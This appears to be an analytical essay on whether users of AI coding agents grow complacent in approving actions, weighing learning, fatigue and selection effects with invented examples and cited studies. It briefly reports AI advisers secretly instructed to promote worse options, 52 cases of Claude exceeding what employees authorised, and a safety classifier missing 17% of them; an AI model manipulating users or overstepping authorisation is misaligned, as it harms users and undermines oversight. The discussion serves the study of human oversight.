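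The trial may exaggerate how strongly agents influence people in ordinary use, because the researchers had instructed the agent to argue for one side. The analysts were also new to farming data, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience as analysts. But ordinary agents also favor some options over others. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

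In another experiment, following the AI's advice was clearly a mistake. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes work by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers increased the share of people preferring a worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, yet more than three-quarters of participants called them helpful.

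These two experiments show how much people can defer at a given moment, but neither shows deference growing as people use an agent more. Such deference could make approvals a poor sign of independent judgment at every level of experience, but it does not explain why experienced users approve more automatically than beginners do.

### Finishing more and understanding less

In their data-analysis experiment, Ma and colleagues rated how involved each of the 20 professionals stayed, on a five-point scale from an agent working alone to full human involvement. People who stayed more involved tended to produce less complete notebooks (a rank correlation of −0.59) but understand their work better (+0.73). Two designers finished everything the task required but could not explain how their models worked.

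Ma and colleagues also conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Notebooks averaged 52% for validity when people left the implementation to the agent and 62% when they steered it themselves. With 20 people and a single 30-minute task, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

Some participants replaced their own checks with the agent's. Two had agents review the work, reached 100% completion, and missed the circular reasoning in their models. One expert gave the whole job to three subagents (agents that the main agent starts) and ran out of time before he could review the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said, adding that this was how he usually worked. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they would be, so surveys that ask developers how closely they check may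 be unreliable.

However, participants also missed errors when they worked without AI. When Ma and colleagues gave them a flawed analysis to review on their own, more than half caught most of the errors visible in the text, but almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with its evidence. A user who misses a mistake in an agent's work may therefore have looked carefully but lacked the skill or time to find it, so not every missed error is a sign of complacency.

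### A high approval rate can be correct

If nearly everything an agent proposes is fine, users should approve nearly everything. In a made-up example, an agent proposes 100 actions, five of which are mistakes, and two users each approve 93% of them. The careful user rejects four of the mistakes and three harmless actions that they would rather do differently. The careless user rejects seven actions at random, which on average catches about one mistake per 300 proposed actions.

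Anthropic's tests of its classifier give a rough idea of how often agents try something dangerous. The company collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorised, and said the set was small because each case required Claude to attempt something dangerous and someone to capture it. If such cases are rare, most of the 7% of prompts that users reject must involve something else, and accepting the other 93% may be sensible. But the collection includes only actions that an employee rejected or that someone flagged later. It omits any that everyone overlooked, which matter most for judging complacency.

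The classifier let through 17% of those 52 actions. Anthropic calls this "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and an improvement for someone who has turned off all permission checks. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for users who see the prompts but no longer read them closely. That figure would be far more informative about approval fatigue than the 93%.

How much checking is enough depends on more than the agent's overall error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably it was easier to tell which of the second system's results needed a closer look. Similarly, a user who knows where an agent tends to fail can catch more errors than another user who checks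 the same share of its work.

### What complacency would look like in logs

Complacency builds up over time, but most of these experiments lasted a single sitting, while logs can cover months of use. If users become complacent, they should check less as they gain experience, even when the agent's error rate stays constant. Learning could explain some of the same decline, since users who start out too doubtful will check less as they see good results. But complacent users keep cutting back even when the checks they skip would be worth more than the effort, and they may cut back as much on risky work as on safe work.

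The two explanations differ most when the agent gets worse. Suppose a user starts with the learning model's invented Beta(8,2) belief, has seen 100 good actions, and skips checks while they expect the agent to be right more than 95% of the time. An update then makes the agent fail on 20% of actions, and half of these failures are visible without checking. After about 70 more actions, or roughly two typical Claude Code sessions, a learner has seen about seven failures, so their estimate falls below 95% and they start checking again. A complacent user sees the same failures, repairs the damage each time, and leaves full auto-approve on.

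This test takes longer when the user has a long history with the agent. Under the same rule, someone who had seen 2,000 good actions would need about 1,970 more actions, or nearly 50 sessions, before resuming checks. An analyst looking only at the week after the update could mistake this user for a complacent one. Real learners would probably give recent failures more weight and react sooner, but the analyst would have to specify how much sooner before treating a slow response as evidence of complacency.

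Fatigue and habit should also produce different patterns in the logs. A tired user will answer prompts faster and reject fewer of them late in a long session, then become more careful after a break. A user acting from habit will keep the last session's settings even when the next job is riskier, however rested they are. Neither pattern is conclusive by itself, since quick approvals may follow a run of easy actions and unchanged settings may be a deliberate choice.

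Experienced users in the February study had a higher interruption rate, which suggests that they had not stopped watching altogether, as the strongest version of this view would predict. But the rate also includes interruptions by users who have not looked at any of the agent's work, such as a user who returns from another window and stops an agent that has been hanging for ten minutes.

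## The case that trusting users are the ones who stay

On the selection view, the share of sessions with full auto-approve could rise from 20% to 40% without any user changing their habits, because the users who reach high session counts trusted the agent from the start.

### An average that rises while nobody changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has two types of user whose behavior never changes. Cautious users turn on full auto-approve in 10% of their sessions, and trusting users in 50%. If 75 of every 100 new users are cautious and 25 are trusting, new users average 20%. If 25 of every 100 users who reach session 750 are cautious and 75 are trusting, the average there is 40%. These averages match the two ends of the curve in Anthropic's February study.

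At sign-up there is one trusting user for every three cautious ones, and at session 750 there are three for every one. Trusting users must therefore be nine times as likely to get that far. This sounds like a lot, but a small difference adds up over 750 sessions. If cautious users are more likely to quit after each session by a constant amount d, the ratio of trusting to cautious users grows by a factor of about e^d per session. It grows ninefold in 750 sessions if

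d = ln 9 / 750 ≈ 0.0029,

or about 0.3 percentage points. For example, trusting users might have a 0.1% chance of quitting after each session and cautious users a 0.39% chance. Out of 1,000 new users, about 118 of the 250 trusting ones would reach session 750, along with about 39 of the 750 cautious ones.

The same two types of user can also reproduce the interruption curve. If cautious users interrupt the agent in 3% of turns and trusting users in 11%, the average is 5% with the first mix and 9% with the second, which matches Anthropic's figures. These rates are invented too, but they fit Anthropic's point that users who approve each action have little need to interrupt. Two styles of supervision that existed all along could therefore explain both curves as well as Anthropic's interpretation, which is that people change how they supervise.

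However, a constant gap in quitting doesn't match the shape of Anthropic's curve. The curve rose by about five percentage points with each doubling of the session count, whereas a constant gap produces most of the rise late. A gap that is wide among beginners and narrows with experience fits much better, and it would narrow this way if most of the cautious users who are going to quit do so early. In the table, the narrowing gap equals 0.81 divided by the number of sessions so far, so it falls from 1.6 percentage points at session 50 to 0.1 at session 750.

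| Sessions | Average auto-approve, constant gap | Average auto-approve, narrowing gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| 200 | 25.0% | 30.3% |
| 400 | 30.7% | 35.7% |
| 750 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The only reason to pick 0.81 is that it fits the curve. The learning model also fits only if we assume a convenient spread in how much errors harm different users, so the shape of the curve is poor evidence for either view.

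The amount of selection needed to explain the curve depends on how much users differ. Full auto-approve is a setting, so some people may always use it and others never. If all users fall into those two groups, those who always use it need to be only 2.7 times as likely to reach session 750, which takes a gap of just 0.13 percentage points in the chance of quitting after each session. If instead cautious users had it on in 15% of sessions and trusting users in 35%, selection could not produce an average of 40%, even if only trusting users stayed. So if selection explains the curve, a sizeable group of users must already have had full auto-approve on in more than 40% of their sessions when they were new. This is a demanding prediction because manual approval is the default, and even a trusting newcomer had to find the setting first.

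### How selection moves an average

The demographers Vaupel and Yashin (1985) described the general problem in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, which examines how a group's average changes as people leave, whether by dying, marrying or finding a job. Their simplest model has two types of people with different risks of leaving. The group's average at any moment is the mean of the two types' values, weighted by how many of each remain, so it moves towards the value of the type less likely to leave.

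One of their examples concerns released prisoners. Suppose 80% have a constant 6% risk of reoffending in each period and the other 20% have a constant 1% risk. Among those who have not yet reoffended, the average risk starts at 5% and falls to about 1.4% after 75 periods. People seem to become less likely to reoffend the longer they stay out of prison, even though nobody's risk has changed.

Vaupel and Yashin add that any characteristic can mislead in this way if it is correlated with the risk of leaving. For delegation, the relationship is

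change in the average = average change within users − covariance of delegation and quitting,

where each term refers to one session. The covariance is negative if users who delegate more are less likely to quit, and selection then pushes the average up. With two types, this push equals the trusting share times the cautious share, times the gap in delegation, times the gap in quitting. At the start of the invented example that is 0.25 × 0.75 × 40 × 0.0029, or about 0.02 percentage points per session. The push disappears if users all delegate equally or if quitting has nothing to do with delegation, so the selection view needs both kinds of difference.

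Over a longer stretch, an analyst can split the rise into two parts. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that new users average 20%, and that the 40% of them who eventually reach session 750 average 40% by then. Those who stayed may have started at 32%, and those who left at 12%. In that case, 8 points of the rise are within-user change, because those who stayed went from 32% to 40%. The other 12 points are a composition effect, because users with lower rates left. Learning and complacency can explain only the within-user change, and measuring those 8 points requires following the same users over time.

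Vaupel and Yashin suggest that analysts should suspect selection when the average follows a different path from the one theory predicts for individuals. That happens here, because if errors do modest harm, the learning model predicts a much faster rise than the curve shows. The slower rise could come from wide differences among users, either in how soon they learn or in how likely they are to stay.

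### Reddit and Wikipedia

*Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) found this pattern in more than a billion comments and submissions on Reddit. The researchers grouped users by the year they joined and by how long they stayed. People who stayed for years had posted more from the beginning, and their activity afterwards was flat or declined slightly. The average number of posts per active user still rose with time since the first post, because less active people left. Users therefore appeared to become more active the longer they stayed.

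Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen (2009) reached a similar conclusion about Wikipedia in *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made*. The most committed editors did significantly more work than others from their first day. Their activity started high, fell a little, and then stayed fairly high.

These cases show that an experience curve can come almost entirely from selection, even in a huge dataset. But they measure how much people contribute, which is linked to staying almost by definition, since someone who posts rarely is already close to leaving. Trust in an agent may not predict staying in the same way. An analyst with Claude Code logs could still use the same method, comparing the first 50 sessions of everyone who later reached 750 with the first 50 sessions of everyone else. If the future heavy users were already near 40%, selection would explain most of the curve, and if they were near 20%, it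 would explain very little.

### Signing up early, staying, and using the agent heavily

Selection can enter an experience curve in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Early adopters may differ from later ones. On Reddit, later cohorts (users grouped by when they joined) levelled off at lower posting rates than earlier ones. In the Claude Code data, only people who signed up early had time to accumulate hundreds of sessions. Someone who joined on 1 January 2026 would have needed nearly 16 sessions a day to reach 750 by 18 February, when Anthropic published the study. The right end of the curve therefore consists almost entirely of people who joined in the autumn, while the left end also includes the many who joined when the user base doubled at the start of 2026. Comparing users only within a cohort removes this difference.

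In the two-type example, selection happens when cautious users quit. Comparing people within a cohort doesn't correct for this, because some members of every cohort leave. An analyst has to estimate what those users would have done if they had stayed.

Heavy use can affect who appears late in the curve even if nobody quits, because only people who averaged about five sessions a day (seven if they worked only on weekdays) could reach session 750. If, for illustration, cautious users opened the agent once a day and trusting users six times, no cautious user would pass session 152 even by staying active for all 152 days of the study, and everyone at session 750 would be a trusting user. This is probably the most serious problem with the February curve, because it does not depend on who leaves. Anthropic noted that its confidence intervals for the interruption rate widened at higher session counts,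 as one would expect if few people got that far.

Heavy use isn't rare among Claude Code users, though. By June 2026, they were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Someone who works with an agent that much could plausibly start several sessions a day without being unusually trusting. But a few very heavy users may account for much of that average, so it doesn't show how typical the people at session 750 were.

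Delegation may increase the number of sessions. A user who turns approvals off no longer has to stay with the agent, and can start a second session while the first one runs. Experience counted in sessions would then be partly a result of delegating. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it reported that among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted the mode, people using it completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). This could mean that less supervision lets people do more, or that busy people choose auto mode.

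Counting experience in days since sign-up would help, because light and heavy users who joined on the same day reach day 100 at the same time. But users who left before then would still be missing from the day-100 data.

### Anthropic's study of long-standing users

Anthropic's March 2026 report on its chat service, subtitled *Learning curves*, also compared how often users succeeded, using Claude to judge conversations from one week in February 2026. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than everyone else.

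They were also 7 points more likely to use Claude for work, and their requests took more years of schooling to understand. If work requests are easier for Claude than personal ones, the gap in success might have nothing to do with skill. When Anthropic compared users within the same narrow tasks, such as financial modelling for a particular company, the gap fell to about 3 points. When it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

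Anthropic interprets this as consistent with learning by doing. It warns about survivorship and self-selection, but says the controls "rule out simple versions of this confounding", such as long-standing users choosing different tasks. That claim is fair, but survivorship and self-selection can both occur even when long-standing and newer users choose the same tasks.

In an invented example, 100 people in one country signed up a year ago and used one model for one task. Fifty were good at writing requests and succeeded 80% of the time, while the other 50 succeeded 60% of the time. Forty of the first group stayed, but only ten of the second did. The users who stayed succeed 76% of the time. If this month's newcomers have the same even mix of skill, they succeed 70% of the time. The gap is 6 percentage points, even though nobody has improved. Controlling for task, model and country doesn't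 change it, because everyone is the same on all three. To remove it, researchers would need to know how good people were when they started, or who left.

Self-selection at sign-up works the same way. If people who started using Claude early were already better at writing requests, they would outperform newcomers on the same task even if nobody had ever quit.

The controls can also remove some real learning. A user who finds out that Claude is bad at a certain kind of question may stop asking such questions, but a comparison within tasks leaves out the benefit of learning this. The 3-point gap could therefore underestimate learning as well as overestimate it.

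The study's finding that long-standing Claude.ai users delegated less is also hard to reconcile with the idea that trusting users stay and therefore delegate more. If trust kept people using both products, long-standing users should delegate more in both. Anthropic had itself suggested a year earlier that experienced users might automate more.

One possible answer is that people who wanted to hand over whole coding jobs may have taken them from Claude.ai to Claude Code, so their remaining chat histories look more collaborative. Since August 2025, the share of Claude.ai use devoted to computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18%, while it had grown on Anthropic's programming interface, where Claude Code sessions appear. On that account, selection lowers delegation in one product and raises it in the other. However, Anthropic measured where tasks went and didn't follow individual users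 between products.

The product also affects how people delegate. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) used a five-point scale to rate how much people left to Claude's judgement. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in Anthropic's chat service and Cowork, another of its agents. About two thirds of that gap arose because people left more to Claude in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output, and the other third because Claude Code users produced different things. A typical blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Because the products differ this much, a rising or falling trend in chat is weak evidence about a trend in approvals.

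### Do users differ, and do the differences last?

Developers differ in how much freedom they give an agent. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers rated 11 activities, such as testing and planning, on a scale from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. Developers delegated testing most readily, but 12% still supervised it closely, and 13% let the agent work independently even on planning.

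Temperament may explain part of this. The survey cites a study of 448 Microsoft developers in which people with a higher tolerance for risk accepted more AI autonomy. But so did people with more experience of AI, as we would expect if trust is learned. Since the study asked each developer only once, it can't show whether the cautious ones had always been cautious or had recently become so. People may also treat different jobs differently, which could account for some of the remaining 70% of the variation.

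Studies that followed the same people over time found that many of them changed how much they trusted the tools. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) tracked students using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. After a first session, 49.3% trusted it more and 16.9% trusted it less. Trust rose more often after that first use and fell more often after extended use. The pattern didn't differ significantly between students who had used Copilot before and those who hadn't. This counts against dividing users into fixed types, but it also doesn't fit the idea that trust grows steadily particularly well.

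People who review agents' work show a clearer trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared the earlier and later decisions of 400 people who reviewed agent-written code, with a median of 17 reviews per person. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same. With so few reviews per person, many of these shifts must be due to chance, but chance alone would make about as many people less approving as more approving.

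Selection can't explain that result, because the same reviewers appear in both halves. But the result doesn't show why they changed, and the rise of about 7 points is much smaller than the 20 points in Anthropic's curve. The two measures are too different to treat the remaining 13 points as an estimate of selection. A reviewer accepts or rejects finished code, usually on a shared project, while a user in full auto-approve gives permission before the agent has done anything.

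### Do users who distrust an agent leave?

The other requirement is a link between trust and staying, and an experiment with an AI tool that draws diagrams gives some support for one. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults each saw ten attempts by the tool, of which one, three or five had failed. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

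People who see more errors therefore value a tool less, which could eventually lead them to drop it. But the effect was modest. Someone who took the success rates at face value and cared only about the average payout would bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents, while participants' bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may also have doubted themselves. A weak link may still be enough, because the two-type example requires a gap of only 0.3 percentage points per session.

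Anthis and colleagues randomly assigned how many errors each person saw, so the low bidders bid less because they had a worse experience, not because they were more cautious to begin with. If that also happens with agents, the users who remain at session 750 will include many who were lucky in their early sessions. All users, including those who quit, would have learned from what they saw, but the curve at that point would include only those whose experiences were favourable. Both selection and learning would then shape the curve, and the average would exaggerate how much a typical newcomer's trust is likely to grow.

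Some people keep using AI even though they distrust it. Beacock and colleagues interviewed daily chatbot users, including a German lawyer who used AI for translation in her practice even though she found its wrong answers so believable that they were hard to spot. Most participants were sceptical about AI's effects on society but didn't plan to change how they used it. People with unstable lives, such as one woman juggling several jobs with little support, tended to rely on chatbots for more sensitive matters. Need may keep these people using AI more than trust does. The interviews don't show whether wary people are as likely to stay as others.

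People also leave for reasons unrelated to trust. In the developer survey, only 9% said cost and usage limits had no effect on their use, and 39% often hit a limit before finishing a task. If trusting and cautious users were equally likely to leave over price, those departures wouldn't affect the average. But heavy delegators may well hit limits first, since an agent that runs longer uses more of the allowance.

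Leaving one product may not mean giving up on agents either. In the same survey, 91% of developers used at least two agents, and 74% used at least three. Someone who disappears from Claude Code's logs may be delegating freely to another company's agent. Someone new to Claude Code may already have a year's experience with other agents. If that person turns on full auto-approve in the first session, the logs will show trust from the start, even though the person learned it by using another agent.

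### Selection can also hide a change

Selection can also work against trusting users. People who delegate heavily are the most exposed when an agent deletes the wrong files, and some may leave after an accident that a cautious user would have prevented. If they do, the average level of trust among the remaining users will understate how much individual users' trust has grown.

In another invented example, 50 cautious users use full auto-approve in 10% of sessions and 50 trusting users use it in 50%, for an average of 30%. Everyone then raises their rate by 10 percentage points, but 35 trusting users and five cautious ones leave after a serious mistake. The remaining 45 cautious users are at 20% and the 15 trusting users at 60%, so the average is still 30%. An analyst looking only at the average would wrongly conclude that experience has no effect on delegation.

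Vaupel and Yashin make the same point with fish. If fatter fish die sooner, the average weight of a species can stay the same from year to year while every surviving fish grows.

In the Reddit data, the average comment became shorter between 2008 and 2014, falling from 204 to 176 on the researchers' measure of length. Yet the average for people who had joined in 2008 rose from 198 to 229, and every later cohort up to 2013 also wrote longer comments in 2014 than in its first year. Growing numbers of newcomers, who wrote shorter comments, pulled the overall average down and hid these increases. Barbosa and colleagues also found that within each cohort, people who wrote long comments tended to leave sooner, which held down the cohort's average.

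The composition effect in the February curve could therefore be negative. If reckless delegators were quitting Claude Code in large numbers, the users who stayed must have changed by more than 20 points to produce the rise Anthropic observed. Selection by heavy use probably has the opposite effect, and we can't tell from the published curve which effect was larger.

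## Does the same person change?

The direct way to find out whether people change is to follow the same users over time. With this kind of data, called a panel, an analyst can compare a user's 500th session with their 50th.

### Removing each user's average

The standard model for a panel splits delegation into parts:

delegation = user's constant + f(experience) + calendar effect + task effect + error

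Here delegation is 1 if a session ran in full auto-approve and 0 otherwise. The user's constant covers everything about a person that stays the same, such as temperament. The function f, which the analyst wants to estimate, describes how delegation changes with experience. The calendar effect covers changes that affect everyone at once, such as a new model. The task effect accounts for users delegating more on some kinds of work, and the error is whatever remains.

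A user's constant is the same in all of that user's sessions, so subtracting the user's own average removes it, and the analyst doesn't have to measure anyone's temperament. The table shows this subtraction for three invented users, one of whom leaves after 200 sessions. Each cell gives the share of sessions in full auto-approve and, in brackets, its difference from that user's average in percentage points.

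| User | Sessions 1–100 | Sessions 101–200 | Sessions 201–300 | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% (−2.5) | 5% (+2.5) | left | 2.5% |
| B | 20% (−5) | 25% (0) | 30% (+5) | 25% |
| C | 40% (−5) | 45% (0) | 50% (+5) | 45% |
| Average of users present | 20% | 25% | 40% | |

The bottom row doubles from 20% to 40%, like the February curve, but each user's bracketed figures rise by 5 points per step, or 10 points in all. The other 10 points appear because A, the most cautious of the three users, left. In the earlier example, where neither type of user changes, every bracketed figure would be zero.

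This method, a fixed-effects model, removes only the differences between users that stay constant over time. If a user moves to a more relaxed employer after 150 sessions, the resulting change may appear in the estimate as an effect of experience. Users may also change at different speeds. The estimate then averages the speeds of the users observed and can't show how A would have behaved after session 200. A user with only one session adds nothing to the estimate, because a single observation always equals its own average.

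### Counting users or counting sessions

The average change in a panel depends on whether users or sessions are weighted equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine users with 100 sessions each raise their use of full auto-approve by 10 percentage points, while one user with 900 sessions doesn't change. Weighting users equally gives an average rise of 9 points, which describes how people change. Weighting sessions equally gives a rise of 5 points, because the heavy user supplies half the sessions. This figure describes the change in the share of the agent's work that goes ahead without approval.

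A regression can also weight users unequally without the analyst noticing. If it fits a straight line to the session number, a user's weight grows with roughly the cube of their number of sessions, because a longer history has more points, spread further apart. The heavy user then has 729 times the weight of each light user, and the estimated change is almost zero. If the regression measures experience in doublings of the session count, which is how Anthropic described its curve, the heavy user has only about ten times the weight. It is safer to estimate the change for each user first and then average the results both ways.

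The choice of weighting hardly mattered in *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of 400 people reviewing agent-written code. The approval rate rose by 6.7 percentage points when each review counted equally and by 6.1 points when each reviewer counted equally.

### Experience, date and cohort

Measuring experience in days creates a problem that more data can't solve, because

days since sign-up = today's date − sign-up date.

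The problem is worst when all the data come from one moment. For its March 2026 report on Claude.ai, Anthropic analyzed conversations from a single week. Personal matters made up 38% of conversations for people who had signed up a year earlier, compared with 44% for the newest users. In a single week's data, users with more experience are also the ones who signed up earlier, so the data can't show whether people turn to more serious uses over time or whether early adopters were always more serious.

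Following people for months only partly isolates the effect of experience. For example, two invented explanations could fit the same logs. In the first, each day of experience raises delegation by 0.1 percentage points, and neither the date nor the cohort matters. In the second, experience has no effect, but a steadily improving agent raises everyone's delegation by 0.1 points a day, and each day's newcomers are by temperament 0.1 points more cautious than the previous day's. Both explanations predict that every user starts at the same level and is 6 points higher after 60 days, so no amount of data on sign-up dates and delegation could distinguish them.

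The second account is plausible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites surveys in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026. The April survey was smaller, but agents were clearly spreading. Later adopters may well be more cautious than early ones.

Each user's constant absorbs these differences between cohorts. But a user's experience and the date still advance together, one day at a time, so the model can't divide a steady rise between them. It can detect bends and jumps. If delegation rises quickly during each cohort's first month and then levels off, experience is the likely cause of the bend. If delegation jumps in all cohorts on the day a new default arrives, the cause is tied to the date rather than to users' experience.

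The analyst has to add an assumption to divide the steady part between experience and calendar time. One option is to assume that experience stops mattering after, say, six months, so any later drift must come from calendar time. That is reasonable if users' beliefs have settled by then, but if users are slowly growing complacent, it would wrongly attribute that change to calendar time. Another option is to assume that people who joined a few weeks apart are alike, and compare them on the same date. This is more plausible for people who joined in neighboring weeks of autumn 2025 than for those who joined before and after the surge in users in early 2026.

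Counting experience in sessions avoids the identity, because two people who joined on the same day may have had 50 and 500 sessions by the same date. The estimate then depends on whether delegation rises faster among heavy users than among light users over the same weeks. Subtracting averages removes differences in their starting levels, but not in how fast they would have changed anyway. Someone who uses an agent all day at work may loosen approvals faster because of the work itself.

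An analyst could instead compare one person's busy and quiet weeks. If sessions change behavior, delegation should rise more over a busy week than over a quiet one. But a busy week may also bring a deadline, which is another reason to skip approvals, and turning approvals off can lead to more sessions.

### Habits and lasting differences

A user who ran the last session in full auto-approve will probably run the next one that way too. In 1981 the economist James Heckman distinguished two possible reasons for a similar pattern, that people who have worked in the past are more likely to work in the future. Past behavior may change later behavior, which economists call state dependence, or people may differ in lasting ways, which they call heterogeneity.

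Lasting differences between users can alone look much like habit. In an invented example, half of all users choose full auto-approve in 90% of their sessions and the other half in 10%, and each session is independent of the user's previous one. Across all users, the session after one in full auto-approve is also in full auto-approve 82% of the time, compared with 18% after any other session. This gap of 64 percentage points comes entirely from differences between users.

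Selection relies on lasting differences between users, while learning and complacency both require that past use change a user's behavior. So if a company turned on full auto-approve for everyone for a month and then restored the old default, users with fixed preferences would return to their old settings, but users whose habits or beliefs had changed might not.

The order of sessions can be used to test whether using full auto-approve makes a person more likely to use it again. Among users who chose it in exactly two of their first four sessions, all six possible orders are equally likely if only lasting differences between users matter. The two sessions are adjacent in three of those orders, so they should be adjacent more than half the time if earlier use encourages later use. However, working on the same harmless project for two days would also make them adjacent. A default that stays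 in place until the user changes it, which Anthropic allows in Claude Code, would have the same effect, so the test works best on sessions in which the user actively chose a mode.

Heckman also described the initial-conditions problem, which arises because records usually begin after the behavior does. A user's first logged session already reflects their temperament and perhaps a year with another company's agent. An analyst who treats that session as a neutral starting point will attribute to past use effects that come from lasting differences between users. The February study included only people who had signed up after September 2025, so its data covered their first Claude Code sessions but not their use of other agents. A partial remedy is to let each user's constant depend on their behavior in the first recorded session.

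A fixed-effects model that includes the previous session's choice to measure habit gives a biased estimate in a short panel, as the economist Stephen Nickell showed in 1981. If users decided each session by tossing a fair coin, the true effect of one session on the next would be zero. With three sessions per user, however, the model would give an estimate of −0.5, as if using full auto-approve made people avoid it next time. This happens because each user's average includes the sessions being compared. The estimate would be −0.1 with eleven sessions and −0.01 with 101. The bias therefore hardly matters for heavy users, but it can hide a real habit in people with only a few sessions.

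In chat logs, users seem to settle into a pattern. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined about 140,000 conversations from about 8,000 users and found that both their requests and their phrasing converged as they gained experience. It cautions designers against assuming that users are actively learning. But a person may settle on a way of asking because it works, so convergence could reflect learning as well as habit.

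Some evidence also suggests that users of coding agents differ in lasting ways. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label the user's style in each session, for example as an expert who corrects small details or as someone who makes vague requests. On average, users showed their most common style in 74.5% of their sessions. Users with only one session raise this average because they always score 100%.

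### What studies of the same people have found

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tracked the same users' approval settings for agents over months. The DoubleAgents study followed its ten participants for only two days. *Habituation at the Gate* comes closest, but it followed people who reviewed agents' finished code rather than supervising the agents while they worked.

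Its data came from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months. When the researchers divided each reviewer's history into tenths, approval rose 14.5 points, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. The same trend appears as a smaller rise of about 7 points between the two halves of the histories, mainly because the halves are closer together in time than the first and last tenths.

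To separate the effect of experience from that of time, the study fitted a regression for each reviewer, predicting approval from the number of reviews so far and the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers, but with date for only 46%. If neither mattered, both figures should be near half, so this is some evidence that experience caused the change. But a person's review count rises with the date, and the regression can separate the two only where that person's pace varied. The individual estimates are also very rough, because the median reviewer had only 17 reviews. The regressions left out 52 people who never approved anything and five who always did, so the 65% excludes some people whose approval rate never changed.

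The study also looked at code written by humans in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' submissions and 37.8% of humans'. Approval of agents' work had risen to 41.7% by July, while approval of humans' work had fallen to 29.1% by June. A general increase in reviewers' leniency therefore can't explain the rise, but improvements in the agents could. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, and they note that all four main agents received updates during 2025.

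They favor habituation, partly because reviewers' comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. This drop is weak grounds for choosing between the explanations, because a reviewer who has correctly learned that the code is good would also check less and find less to comment on.

Anthropic's August 2026 article on auto mode reports a faster decline. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester faced only one such command, so the two figures describe different people. The drop could reflect fatigue, but only testers whose sessions produced many prompts could have seen the command late, and they may have been less careful from the start.

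In research on products other than AI agents, studies that separate newcomers from established users often find that newcomers account for much of a trend. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large shifts in how people used AI chatbots, mostly because new users arrived with different habits. Active users' own habits usually changed much less, and some changed in the opposite direction. For example, the most active users made fewer image requests over time, while image requests rose overall.

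*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by applying a fixed-effects model to 1,712 people who were active on an online practice platform both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These established users did not move towards the style of practice associated with AI, while people who joined later arrived with different patterns. These results make it plausible that newcomers shape trends in agent use too. But watching an agent succeed or fail hundreds of times gives people more reason to change than choosing what to ask a chatbot or how to practice a skill.

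Opinions about coding tools can also be stable. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 77% of participants who answered two surveys six months apart gave the same productivity rating both times. Over the same period, the share who said their experience as developers had worsened in at least one respect rose from 14% to 27%. A person's view of a tool's usefulness can therefore stay the same while their view of working with it changes. Neither rating measures how closely they check its output.

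### Trust and delegation within one person

Even if a user delegates more over time, their trust may not have risen. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) measured trust and delegation separately. Its 56 participants, mostly computer science students in Milan, each completed seven trials. In each trial they watched a video, inspected an AI's answer to a question about it and rated their trust from 0 to 4. They then said whether, for a similar video, they would refuse the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully.

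The researchers split each trust rating into the participant's own average and the distance from that average, much as the table of invented users splits delegation. They estimated how each part and task order related to choosing a stronger form of delegation.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust one point above the person's own average | 2.71 | 14.97 (7.14 to 31.37) |
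| Person's average trust one point higher | 4.39 | 80.42 (28.01 to 230.86) |
| Each later task | 0.20 | 1.22 (1.02 to 1.45) |

The odds ratio of 15 matches the exponential of the coefficient, apart from rounding. It multiplies the odds of delegating fully, not the probability, so a participant with a 10% chance of doing so would have a 62% chance after a one-point rise in trust. This effect is for an individual participant. Because participants differed enormously in their general willingness to delegate, the odds ratio for the same rise is smaller when averaged over the whole group, at about 2.7 by a standard approximation.

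The odds ratio between people is more than five times the one within people, so a study that compared only trusting people with wary ones would overstate how much a change in trust alters one person's choices. Even when participants rated their trust at 3 or 4, they refused help or chose to verify the result 79.3% of the time.

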